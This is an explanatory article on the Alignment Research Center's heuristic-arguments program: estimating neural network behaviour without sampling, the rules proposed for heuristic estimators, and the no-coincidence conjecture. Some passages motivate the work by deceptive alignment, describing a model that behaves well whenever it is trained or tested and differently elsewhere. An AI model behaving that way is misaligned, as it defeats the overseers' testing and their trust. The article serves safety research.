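# Heuristic arguments: the Alignment Research Center's program to explain and predict neural networks without sampling

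## What heuristic arguments are and why a safety group studies them

A heuristic argument is reasoning that supports an estimate without proving it, and that a further argument can overturn. Number theorists often use such arguments. Nobody has proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but a short probability calculation gives good reason to expect it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded to work on aligning AI systems with human interests, wants to develop algorithms that carry out this kind of informal reasoning and apply them to neural networks. It hopes to work out from a network's internals how the network behaves on average, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

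### Proof, sampling and heuristic argument

Suppose a computer program takes a string of bits and returns 0 or 1, and we want to know how often it returns 1. If the string has 20 bits, we can run the program on all of the roughly one million possible inputs, but no computer could finish doing this for a 256-bit string.

A proof that the program always returns 1 would settle the question, and a short proof usually also shows why the program does so. But a proof has to rule out every correlation or coincidence that might make the conclusion false, which makes proofs very hard to find. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) doubt that it is reasonable to expect formal proofs of even very simple properties of very small machine learning models.

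Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the program on, say, a thousand random inputs and averages the results, takes far less computation. If all thousand results are 1, the true average is almost certainly close to 1. Christiano and colleagues concede that this is more convincing than a heuristic estimate, because a random sample leaves no room for an overlooked consideration. But they object that it shows only that there is some reason for the result, not what the reason is. Sampling would give the same answer even if someone had cryptographically scrambled the program's code so that nobody could read it.

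A heuristic argument works from the code, as a proof does, but fills the gaps with default guesses. The most important default is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows how they are related. If one event has probability 1/2 and another 1/3, and nothing known connects them, the estimated probability that both happen is 1/6.

Such guesses can be badly wrong. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs $x$ and $x+1$ that are both prime, and hence infinitely many in all. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. For primes that differ by two, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30 percent. In both cases, the estimate changes because of a further argument about how one number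 being prime affects the chance that the other is. ARC therefore wants an algorithm that takes in a set of arguments and returns a best guess based on all of them.

### Counting prime factors

The difference between sampling and this kind of deduction is easiest to see in a problem that doesn't involve AI. One such problem, from the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay giving one researcher's personal views, is to find what fraction of the whole numbers from 1 to $2^{30}$ (a little over a billion) have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 qualifies because it has two prime factors, but 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 does not because it has three.

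Give each number $i$ a score $\lambda(i)$, which is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. Among the first ten numbers, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 score +1 (the number 1 has no prime factors, and zero is even), while 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 score −1. The average score over the whole range is

$$S = \frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}} \lambda(i),$$

and the fraction in question is $(1+S)/2$. If $S$ is zero, exactly half of the numbers qualify.

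Now suppose we have time to check only $m$ = 1,000 numbers, and that 480 of them score +1 and 520 score −1. The scores then add up to −40.

Someone who is sampling divides this total by the number of checks:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{\text{checked } i} \lambda(i) = \frac{-40}{1000} = -0.04.$$

The estimated fraction is then 48 percent. Dividing by $m$ means assuming that the billion unchecked numbers resemble the thousand checked ones. That assumption is sound for a random sample, though the estimate is noisy. With 1,000 draws, an average of this kind is typically off by about 0.03.

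The mechanistic estimate begins from a presumption about $\lambda$ itself, namely that it is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number gives no information about its value at another. Before any checking, every term in the sum therefore has an expected value of zero, and so does $S$. Checking a number replaces one of those zeros with a true score and leaves all the others as they were. After a thousand checks the best guess for the entire sum is −40, and since $S$ is an average over all $2^{30}$ terms, the divisor is $2^{30}$:

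$$\frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{\text{checked } i} \lambda(i) = \frac{-40}{2^{30}} \approx -0.00000004.$$

The estimated fraction stays within two millionths of a percentage point of one half. Each checked number changes the estimate only by its own share of the total.

Sampling therefore requires a representative set of numbers, while the mechanistic estimator can use the numbers from 1 to 1,000, because it relies only on the fact that their scores are terms in the sum. The mechanistic estimator can also pick its numbers at random, so randomness doesn't distinguish the two methods. Christiano and colleagues likewise point out that averaging over a fixed, random-looking list of inputs is still effectively sampling, even though it involves no chance.

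Both presumptions about $\lambda$ could have been false. Mathematicians have proved that it averages out to zero, but not that its values are independent. When a presumption fails, the mechanistic estimate can be very inaccurate. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a network takes $n$-bit inputs and the only argument available suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while the mechanistic estimate is $100/2^n$, which is close to zero when $n$ is large.

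Anyone who had to bet would bet on 1. ARC answers that if the network always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why, and an estimator given that explanation will also return 1. Without it, the estimator has to stay near zero. The method's estimates are therefore only as good as the arguments it is given, and ARC's answer works only if a suitable argument always exists.

### From prime factors to neural networks

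A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using a large table of coefficients called weights, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The intermediate numbers computed for a given input are called activations. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how bad the network's outputs are. The input distribution specifies which inputs occur and how often. The inputs might be strings of random bits, or the messages that people send to a chatbot.

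If $f_\theta$ is a network with weights $\theta$, and $D$ is the input distribution, the quantity ARC wants to estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f_\theta(x)],$$

the average of $f_\theta(x)$ over inputs $x$ from $D$. This is the same kind of object as $S$, an average over too many cases to check. The function can include whatever one cares about: the loss, say, or a score of 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for anything else.

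Developers now learn about such averages almost entirely by running the model. They choose weights that do well on training examples and judge safety on examples held out from training. Christiano and colleagues think this approach has trouble with rare failures, inputs unlike those in the test, and answers that look right but that the model produces for an unexpected reason.

If a model fails badly on one input in a billion, a test of a million inputs will miss the failure 999 times out of 1,000, but a model that handles billions of requests will still run into it. Knowing something about the model's structure could greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of such a failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a deliberately simple example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million.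 The catastrophe then has a probability of $10^{-18}$, and sampling would need roughly $10^{18}$ runs to measure it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC doesn't expect the failures of real networks to divide so neatly into independent conditions.

Enough sampling would eventually expose a failure that is merely rare. Deceptive alignment is a harder problem. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because someone is training or watching it, and would behave differently elsewhere. It could pass a billion tests as easily as a thousand, since it behaves well whenever it is tested. Generalizing from checked cases to unchecked ones was harmless for prime factors, but it fails here because training has shaped the behavior that the testers observe.

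This is why the $2^{30}$ divisor is so strict. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that a mechanistic method never assumes that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, and this rule applies to the parts of a model as well as the whole. Two neurons whose activations are correlated on a hundred samples may not be correlated in general. Examining neurons one by one is not enough either, because deception would lie in how they interact, even if each neuron is too simple to deceive anyone. ARC therefore looks for ways to split an estimate into terms that are simple and, as far as anyone can tell, uncorrelated with one another. It has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and relies on this rule and a set of examples.

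The suspicion applies only to the model, not to the world around it. One can learn how often people ask a chatbot for homework help only by counting, and ARC accepts this because no training process has tuned such facts to look good to an evaluator.

If the methods worked, ARC would use them during training. An algorithm would track the weights as they changed, record each new piece of structure as it formed, and pass this record, which ARC calls an explanation or advice, to an estimator. The estimator would use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and developers would train the model further to lower that probability. The explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network itself, whereas most interpretability research aims to help people understand what a model is doing. The plan is a long way from practice, and the researcher who describes it acknowledges that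 ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and turning it into advice.

### How the program developed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) came to heuristic arguments through another problem, which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in their 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model may build up an internal picture of the world that its outputs do not reflect, and the problem is how to get at that picture. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists the report first among the group's major publications. A visitor to ARC gives an example in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Developers train a model to predict a security camera's footage, to help prevent bank robberies. A burglar tampers with the camera, and the model correctly predicts footage in which all is well, even though it may in some sense know that the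 footage no longer shows what is happening in the bank. The visitor thought the idea made philosophical sense but could not see what experiments it implied for existing models.

If researchers could formally explain why a model usually predicts an undisturbed bank, they might notice when a different mechanism produced the same prediction. They first needed an account of what such an explanation is, a problem ARC set out in its 2022 paper. ARC proposed several properties that a good estimator should have and reported that it knew of no estimator with all of them. It later tested its ideas on small language models, where a method inspired by heuristic arguments estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did, but not better than a direct search for inputs that trigger them.

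Until 2025, ARC produced mechanistic estimates with no particular benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough. It now asks whether an estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this is always possible, given a suitable explanation. The new standard made success and failure much easier to recognize, but it also took the research further from the systems that motivate it. The summary of a talk titled *Low probability estimation* describes the team's move from language models to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

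Christiano was away from ARC for part of this period. According to the OpenAI Foundation's September 2026 announcement that he was joining its board, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded ARC, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. (ARC's own project for evaluating models, ARC Evals, became the separate organization METR and is not involved in the work on heuristic arguments.) Christiano now describes himself as ARC's executive director, a post he returned to in 2026 to advance the research agenda.

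In his account, the plan depends on two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding those explanations for the behavior of neural networks is tractable.

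## Heuristic estimators and the rules proposed for them

A proof checker takes a mathematical statement and a purported proof, and reports whether the proof is valid. It doesn't have to find the proof, and rejecting one doesn't settle whether the statement is true. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues proposed a counterpart for heuristic arguments, called a heuristic estimator. The estimator is still hypothetical, and most of the work since then has been on deciding what rules it should obey.

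### What an estimator takes in and returns

A heuristic estimator is an efficient algorithm that computes

$$G(Y \mid \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m).$$

Here $Y$ is a formal expression that defines a number, such as the number of twin primes below $2^{256}$ or the average output of a neural network. The $\pi$'s are heuristic arguments, written in a formal language, like proofs for a proof checker. The estimator outputs a single number, the best guess of $Y$ given those arguments. With no arguments, it returns a default guess. To estimate how likely a statement is to be true, we let $Y$ be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

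An estimator has to accept several arguments at once, because one may give a reason to think that $Y$ is large and another a reason to think that it is small. A proof checker doesn't have to do this, because a single valid proof settles the matter.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Without this limit, an estimator could satisfy the definition by ignoring the arguments and computing $Y$ by brute force. With the limit, the hard part is finding the arguments, and the estimator only has to work out what they jointly imply.

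The definition alone still allows some very bad estimators. Suppose that the only arguments allowed are proofs that $Y$ lies between two bounds, and that $G$ returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds proved so far. Let $A$ and $B$ each be either 0 or 1, and suppose nobody can prove anything more about them. The products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $G$ returns 1/2 for each. These estimates add up to 2, but the products always add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the others equal 0.

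### Revising the twin-prime estimate

Twin primes show what a good estimator would have to do. Take the million whole numbers that start at one billion, and ask for how many of them, $x$, both $x$ and $x+2$ are prime. About one number in 20.7 is prime at this size, since $\ln 10^9 \approx 20.7$. If no argument connects $x$ with $x+2$, the presumption of independence gives

$$10^6 \times \frac{1}{20.7} \times \frac{1}{20.7} \approx 2{,}330.$$

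Now someone points out that every prime of this size is odd. If $x$ is prime, then $x+2$ is odd too. An odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number we know nothing about, so the estimate doubles to about 4,660.

The next argument concerns divisibility by 3. Two unrelated numbers both escape it with probability $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$. But $x$ and $x+2$ both escape it only when $x$ leaves a remainder of 2, which happens one time in three. Since 1/3 is three quarters of 4/9, the estimate falls to about 3,490. The same reasoning for 5 multiplies it by 15/16, which brings it to about 3,270. For any odd prime $p$ the factor is

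$$\frac{1 - 2/p}{(1 - 1/p)^2},$$

which gets closer to 1 as $p$ grows. With every prime included, the estimate settles at about 3,070. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters for large numbers. It seems to agree with the data, but nobody has proved it.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such an estimate can be wrong. The first is chance. The same method predicts about one twin-prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but we wouldn't be surprised to find none or three. The second is that someone may find a new argument. The estimator's probabilities don't account for this possibility, so a new argument can sharply lower even an estimate of 100 percent.

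This happens with the equation $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$. Treating sums of two cubes as unrelated to cubes suggests that the equation almost certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers, though very few. But an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. A search finds no small solutions, so the estimated probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

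### Six desirable properties

The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. The authors state four of them formally and two only informally.

| Property | What it requires | An example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Constant expectations | $G(c \mid \Pi) = c$ for any number $c$ | Hedging about a number that is written out in full |
| Linearity | $G(aX + bY \mid \Pi) = a\,G(X \mid \Pi) + b\,G(Y \mid \Pi)$ | The midpoint estimator, whose estimates of the parts add up to 2 instead of 1 |
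| Respect for proofs | A proof that $X \geq 0$ yields an argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ at or above 0, whatever other arguments anyone adds | A negative estimate for the average of a square |
| Independence of irrelevant arguments (informal) | An argument with no bearing on $X$ leaves the estimate of $X$ alone | Revising the twin-prime count because of an argument about billiard balls |
| Invariance to repetition and rearrangement | Only the set of arguments matters | Siding with whoever spoke last, or most often |
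| Presumption of independence (informal) | $G(XY \mid \Pi) = G(X \mid \Pi)\,G(Y \mid \Pi)$ if $\Pi$ gives no reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related | Assuming a correlation that nobody has pointed out |

Here $\Pi$ stands for the whole set of arguments. Linearity and respect for proofs together imply that, given a proof that two quantities are equal, the estimator can be made to give them the same estimate.

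The list does not require that every valid argument improve the estimate, because no estimator could do that. An estimator given only the argument about divisibility by 3 would lower its twin-prime estimate from 2,330 to about 1,750, moving further from 3,070. The 2022 paper gives a similar example with $a^4 + b^4 = c^4$. It first estimates a 2.8 percent chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3 percent, and noticing that any solution can be scaled up into others lowers it to 1.4 percent. Two more corrections, for how fourth powers are distributed, raise it to 1.7 and then 2.2 percent. All of these steps are reasonable, but the equation has no solution, so the last two made the estimate worse.

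One reason why Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties is that the presumption of independence, applied naively, conflicts with respect for proofs. Suppose that $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1. Arguments show that $X$ and $Y$ have a covariance of 0.9 (a strong tendency to rise and fall together), and that $Y$ and $Z$ do too, but no argument mentions $X$ and $Z$. If we presume that $X$ and $Z$ are unrelated and set their covariance to 0, linearity gives

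$$G\big(\mathbb{E}[(X - 2Y + Z)^2]\big) = 6 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2.$$

A square can't have a negative average. Cumulant propagation, an estimator from the same paper, has the other five properties but can estimate a negative average for a square.

Replacing every negative estimate with zero would discard the information behind it, and a simple version of this fix breaks linearity. Since $X$ and $Z$ are both correlated with $Y$, a better default is to guess that the covariance of $X$ and $Z$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which makes the estimate 0.42. This works for pairs of variables. For relations among larger groups, the authors knew of no fix that avoids an exponential increase in running time.

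### Combining the rules on boolean circuits

A boolean circuit is simpler than a neural network. It takes a string of bits, passes them through gates such as AND and OR, and outputs a single bit. The quantity to estimate is $p(C)$, the fraction of inputs on which circuit $C$ outputs 1.

The presumption of independence can give a wrong estimate even for a tiny circuit. In an example from the 2022 paper, the output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is 1. If each gate is independently 1 with probability 3/8, the output is 1 with probability $2 \times 3/8 \times 5/8$, or about 0.47. But the two gates share an input, and the true probability is 0.25.

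Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), examines which of the rules an efficient algorithm can obey in this setting. Linearity here means that the estimate for a circuit must equal the average of the estimates for the circuit with some input fixed at 0 and with that input fixed at 1. Respect for proofs means that if someone proves a linear inequality between the probabilities of several circuits, the estimates must satisfy it too.

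Neyman gives an algorithm that does both in polynomial time. It collects the inequalities proved in $\Pi$ and adds the equations that must hold between circuits that differ only in which inputs are fixed. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find estimates that satisfy all these constraints. If the arguments don't mention $C$, the algorithm extends the estimates to $C$ with a linear model.

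So these two rules are compatible, but many sets of estimates usually satisfy the constraints, and the algorithm returns whichever one it happens to find. Neyman considers a less arbitrary choice, the center of the region of permitted estimates. For three circuits $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ about which nobody knows anything, the center puts each probability at 1/2, as one would hope. But if we add a fourth circuit that outputs 1 exactly when the other three all do, along with the inequalities that relate it to them, the estimate for $C_1$ rises from 1/2 to 14/25. It rises even though these inequalities hold for any three circuits and so carry no information about $C_1$. The center shifts upward because the fourth probability has a wider range when the first three are high (0.2 if all three are 0.9) than when they are low (0.1 if all three are 0.1).

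The estimator can therefore obey linearity and respect for proofs and still break the rule about irrelevant arguments. Neyman also considers a rule that looks modest, 0-1 boundedness, which requires the estimated probability to lie between 0 and 1 for every circuit and every set of arguments. He proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can satisfy this rule together with linearity and respect for proofs unless P = PP. If P = PP, a computer could quickly decide whether more than half of any circuit's inputs make it output 1, which complexity theorists do not expect to be possible.

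Respect for proofs doesn't by itself guarantee boundedness, even though $0 \leq p(C) \leq 1$ is easy to prove. It guarantees the bound for any one circuit only once someone supplies the proof. Fixing each input of a circuit with $n$ inputs to one of its two values gives $2^n$ different circuits, and boundedness applies to all of them without a proof for each.

An efficient estimator for circuits must therefore give up linearity or respect for proofs, or sometimes return a probability below 0 or above 1. Christiano and colleagues had already counted such values as a defect of their own circuit estimator. Their six properties don't require probability estimates to stay between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't show that the six are incompatible.

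### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

Since many different estimators can satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs, ARC looked for another rule to narrow the choice. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any error it could predict.

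The running example is the sum $Y$ of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate for the sum is 90. Given a proof $\pi_{101}$ that the digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, the estimate becomes $5 + 19 \times 4.5 = 90.5$. Adding a proof that the digit for $\sqrt{102}$ is 4 brings it back to 90, and with proofs for all twenty digits it equals the true value of 78.

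Now ask the estimator, before it has received $\pi_{101}$, what its estimate will be afterwards. The answer could be anything from 85.5 (if the digit is 0) to 94.5 (if it is 9), and these possibilities average 90, which is the current estimate. The first proposed rule, iterated estimation, generalizes this. For any set of arguments $\Pi$ and any smaller set $\Pi'$ contained in it,

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

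The outer $G$ is given only the arguments in $\Pi'$. Its estimate of what $G$ would output given all of $\Pi$ must equal its estimate of the quantity itself.

Probability theory has a law of the same form. If $\mathcal{H}'$ is some partial information about a random quantity $Y$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is that information plus more, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathcal{H}] \mid \mathcal{H}'\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathcal{H}'].$$

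A weather forecaster who expects tomorrow's data to raise her estimate of the chance of rain should raise it today. The analogy with heuristic estimators is limited because the digits of $\sqrt{101}$, unlike tomorrow's weather, are already fixed, and an estimate of them is uncertain only because the estimator hasn't calculated them.

The second rule, error orthogonality, also prevents the estimator from using one estimate to predict the error in another. For any quantities $X$ and $Y$, and any sets $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ contained in $\Pi$,

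$$G\big((Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)) \cdot G(X \mid \Pi_1) \mid \Pi_2\big) = 0.$$

Let $X$ be the digit for $\sqrt{101}$, let $\Pi$ and $\Pi_1$ both contain just $\pi_{101}$, and let $\Pi_2$ be empty. The first factor is then the error in the estimate of the sum after the first digit is known, which comes entirely from the other nineteen digits. The second factor is the first digit, which doesn't help predict the other nineteen, so the estimated product is 0.

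The result changes if the estimate of $Y$ hasn't taken $\pi_{101}$ into account. The first digit is then part of the error, so a high digit goes with a high error, and the expected product is 8.25, the variance of a random digit. This is why the rule requires $\Pi$ to include $\Pi_1$. Where the rule fails, adding some multiple of $G(X \mid \Pi_1)$ to the estimate of $Y$ would improve it. Error orthogonality also has a counterpart in probability theory, where the error of a conditional expectation is uncorrelated with anything computed from the information already used.

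Both rules are appealing, but Christiano and colleagues report two problems with using them to find an estimator. First, a programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by cheating. Whenever $G$ is given an expression of the form $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ to estimate, it could skip the outer calculation and return $G(Y \mid \Pi')$. They want the rule to follow from how $G$ handles expressions in general, and they leave open whether this trick would still work if $G$ also had to satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. Second, even the simplest equation that either rule implies contains the code of $G$ itself, so it gives a designer who hasn't yet written $G$ little guidance on how to handle simple inputs.

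Another proposed rule, called accuracy, avoids nesting one $G$ inside another. It replaces the outer $G$ with a true average over some known distribution of problems, and requires the errors over that distribution to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. One test case was the permanent of a square matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. Computing it exactly is intractable for large matrices, but one can estimate it from the row sums, the column sums, or the sum of all the entries. Linear regression combines these three estimates accurately over random matrices, but it subtracts a multiple of the third. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the combined estimate is negative, although the permanent is 0. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the third is more natural and never gives a negative answer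 for a matrix without negative entries, but it fails the accuracy test.

Similar difficulties arose in a second problem, estimating the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables. Finding the exact linear combination of even two partial estimates is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. An approximate combination is feasible when the partial estimates do not overlap too much. The researchers gave up on accuracy as a substitute for the two earlier rules, partly for these reasons and partly because the choice of distribution seemed arbitrary.

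### Cherry-picked arguments and trained predictors

A dishonest person can mislead a heuristic estimator using only true statements, whereas a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. Suppose that $Y$ is the sum of a thousand terms, half of them +1 and half −1, and that the default estimate for each is 0. If someone computes the 500 positive terms and presents only those, the estimate rises to 500, although the true sum is 0.

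Christiano and colleagues accept that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them, and that in some cases cherry-picking can stop an estimator from settling on a reasonable value. They ask an estimator to resist cherry-picking only where a large revision would astonish experts. For twin primes, some formal version of the usual argument should keep the estimate near the expected value, whatever other arguments an adversary adds. They knew of no general estimator that meets this requirement.

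The 2024 paper suggests grading the arguments instead of changing the estimator. Surprise accounting, which Jacob Hilton described in 2024, penalizes an argument for each computation it presents. The list of 500 positive terms would receive a much larger penalty than a short argument that explained why the terms cancel. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this would not stop a cherry-picked argument from skewing the estimate. It would, however, help a search favor better arguments. That may be enough for ARC, which plans to generate the arguments with its own algorithm during training, but only if the search does not tend to favor reassuring answers.

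Another objection is that heuristic estimators don't need to be formalized, because developers could train a neural network to predict the values of mathematical expressions, and it might learn to weigh arguments better than any rule we could write down. The 2022 paper says in a footnote that such a network may well be a good heuristic estimator, but that ARC wants to understand what it would have learned, and mainly wants to use heuristic arguments to reason about neural networks.

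This reply is rather weak, because it states a preference without showing that the trained predictor would do the job worse. ARC's concern about deceptive alignment gives a better answer. We would trust the predictor because it had done well on the cases we could check, and ARC wants to avoid this inference from checked to unchecked cases. Using one opaque network to check another would bring back the original problem. The objection still applies for anyone who is less worried about deception and simply wants good estimates.

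### What still has no accepted definition

Two of the six original properties have never been stated precisely. Neyman notes that it seems difficult to define formally when an argument is irrelevant, and the 14/25 example shows why this matters. The presumption of independence is clear for two quantities when nothing is known about them, but not for a large group when only some of the relationships are known. There is also no agreed measure of how good an argument is. Length is the obvious candidate, but it ignores the fact that some steps are much more surprising than others.

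The principle that errors should be unpredictable is in a similar position. In October 2024, Christiano and colleagues still thought it plausible that adding one more formal property to linearity and respect for proofs would rule out every unreasonable estimator, but they were not satisfied with any of the several properties they had tried.

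## Whether every surprising behavior has an explanation

Heuristic estimates are only as good as the arguments behind them, so ARC's program depends on its first bet, which is that every surprising fact about a computation has a reason someone could state. The idea comes from mathematics, where many people believe it but nobody has proved it.

### Gowers's principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asks in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023) why his colleagues feel sure of statements they cannot prove. Part of his answer is what he calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is an explanation for it.

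Nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often in π, or even that its decimal expansion doesn't eventually contain only 0s and 1s. Yet computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits without finding a pattern. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would make the bias visible within the first million digits. He concludes that there is almost certainly no bias.

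When outrageous coincidences do turn up, they tend to have reasons. The number

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

is within a trillionth of a whole number. Number theory explains why: the expression equals a sum whose first two terms are $640320^3$ and 744, and whose remaining terms are tiny.

A reason in this sense does not have to be a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 post by Eric Neyman, gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic explanation for this bias, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

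Christiano makes a similar claim about physics and computer science. If we simulate billiard balls, or run a search algorithm on random logic puzzles, the results often surprise us at first. He says that in essentially every case, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their analysis to roughly match the experiment. He thinks the same is very likely true of neural networks. A trained network has a far lower loss than a random one. This is a surprising fact about its weights, so the weights should contain a reason for it.

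### Whether the record is biased

Mathematicians choose what to study, and they prefer questions that promise a satisfying answer. When they can't explain a pattern, they call it an open problem and never count it as evidence against the principle. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) argues that mathematicians' regular success at finding good reasons is strange, given results in complexity theory about proofs. Such selection would make their success less strange.

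Gowers limits the principle to statements that are sufficiently "natural". Roughly, a statement is more natural the less it depends on particular constants. This is awkward for ARC, because we can't state a fact about a trained network without specifying billions of particular weights.

A reader raised a similar objection in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The reader argued that arbitrary objects, such as a randomly chosen program that happens to run for 15,000 steps without stopping, vastly outnumber nice ones like π, and that most truths about arbitrary objects have no shorter explanation than "we checked".

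ARC's researchers replied that they rely on counting, not on mathematical taste. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance, about ten of them will happen, and none of the ten needs a reason. An event needs a reason only when it is far too unlikely for the number of candidates to account for it. The physicist Freeman Dyson, writing for Edge, said he believed that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five, but that this can't be proved. The claim probably has no reason behind it, which is consistent with the principle because a match between large numbers is unlikely anyway.

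The counting rule is a better answer than an appeal to taste, and it applies to networks because it accounts for the bits needed to specify the weights. But it only identifies which facts should have explanations. To find out whether they do, we would need surprising objects chosen without regard to whether anyone could explain them.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's conjecture describes such a collection. It concerns reversible circuits, which are boolean circuits whose gates never lose information, so that every output comes from exactly one input. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, called a verifier, that reads the circuit and an explanation $\pi$ and meets two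 conditions:

1. For every $C$ that has the property, there is an explanation $\pi$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, for which $V(C, \pi) = 1$ (the verifier accepts).
2. For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no such $\pi$ exists.

Neyman suggests building a random circuit from $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates. Each gate is chosen at random from the $8! = 40{,}320$ reversible functions on three bits, and the wiring between layers is random too.

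To see why the property is surprising, let $n = 4$. The circuit takes 12 bits, and 256 of its 4,096 inputs end in four zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs at random, each of these 256 has a 1/16 chance of landing on an output that ends in four zeros, so we expect about 16 hits. Treating the chances as independent, the probability of no hits at all is

$$\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{256} \approx 7 \times 10^{-8},$$

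or about one in 15 million. In general the probability is

$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n},$$

which falls extremely fast. At $n = 20$ it is about $10^{-455{,}000}$. There are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ circuits of the kind Neyman describes at that size, so if the property arose only by luck, we wouldn't expect a single one of them to have it.

Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns inputs ending in zeros into outputs ending in ones. The reason is obvious from that circuit's structure. If the conjecture is true, every other circuit with the property also has some structure that a short enough explanation can describe.

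The property looks contrived because simpler versions failed. ARC first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. But for many natural kinds of random circuit, nearly every circuit gives the same output on all inputs, so always outputting 1 is not surprising. A verifier could also ignore the explanation and run the circuit on a few random inputs. With the reversible version, finding an input that violates the property in a random circuit takes about $2^n$ tries, which is infeasible for large $n$.

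### Why the verifier is allowed mistakes

The verifier must accept every circuit that has the property, but it may also accept up to 1 percent of random circuits, nearly all of which lack the property. Without this allowance, the conjecture would almost certainly be false.

We can show that a circuit lacks the property by presenting one input ending in zeros whose output also ends in zeros. Showing that a circuit has the property means ruling out all $2^{2n}$ candidate inputs, which can be as hard as showing that a logic puzzle has no solution. We can build a circuit that flips its last $n$ bits unless its first $n$ bits solve a given puzzle, and that circuit has the property exactly when the puzzle is unsolvable. If the verifier could never make a mistake, $\pi$ would amount to a short proof of unsolvability. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that if every "yes"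 answer to a problem has a short, checkable certificate, every "no" answer does too. Most complexity theorists reject this claim, and so do ARC's researchers.

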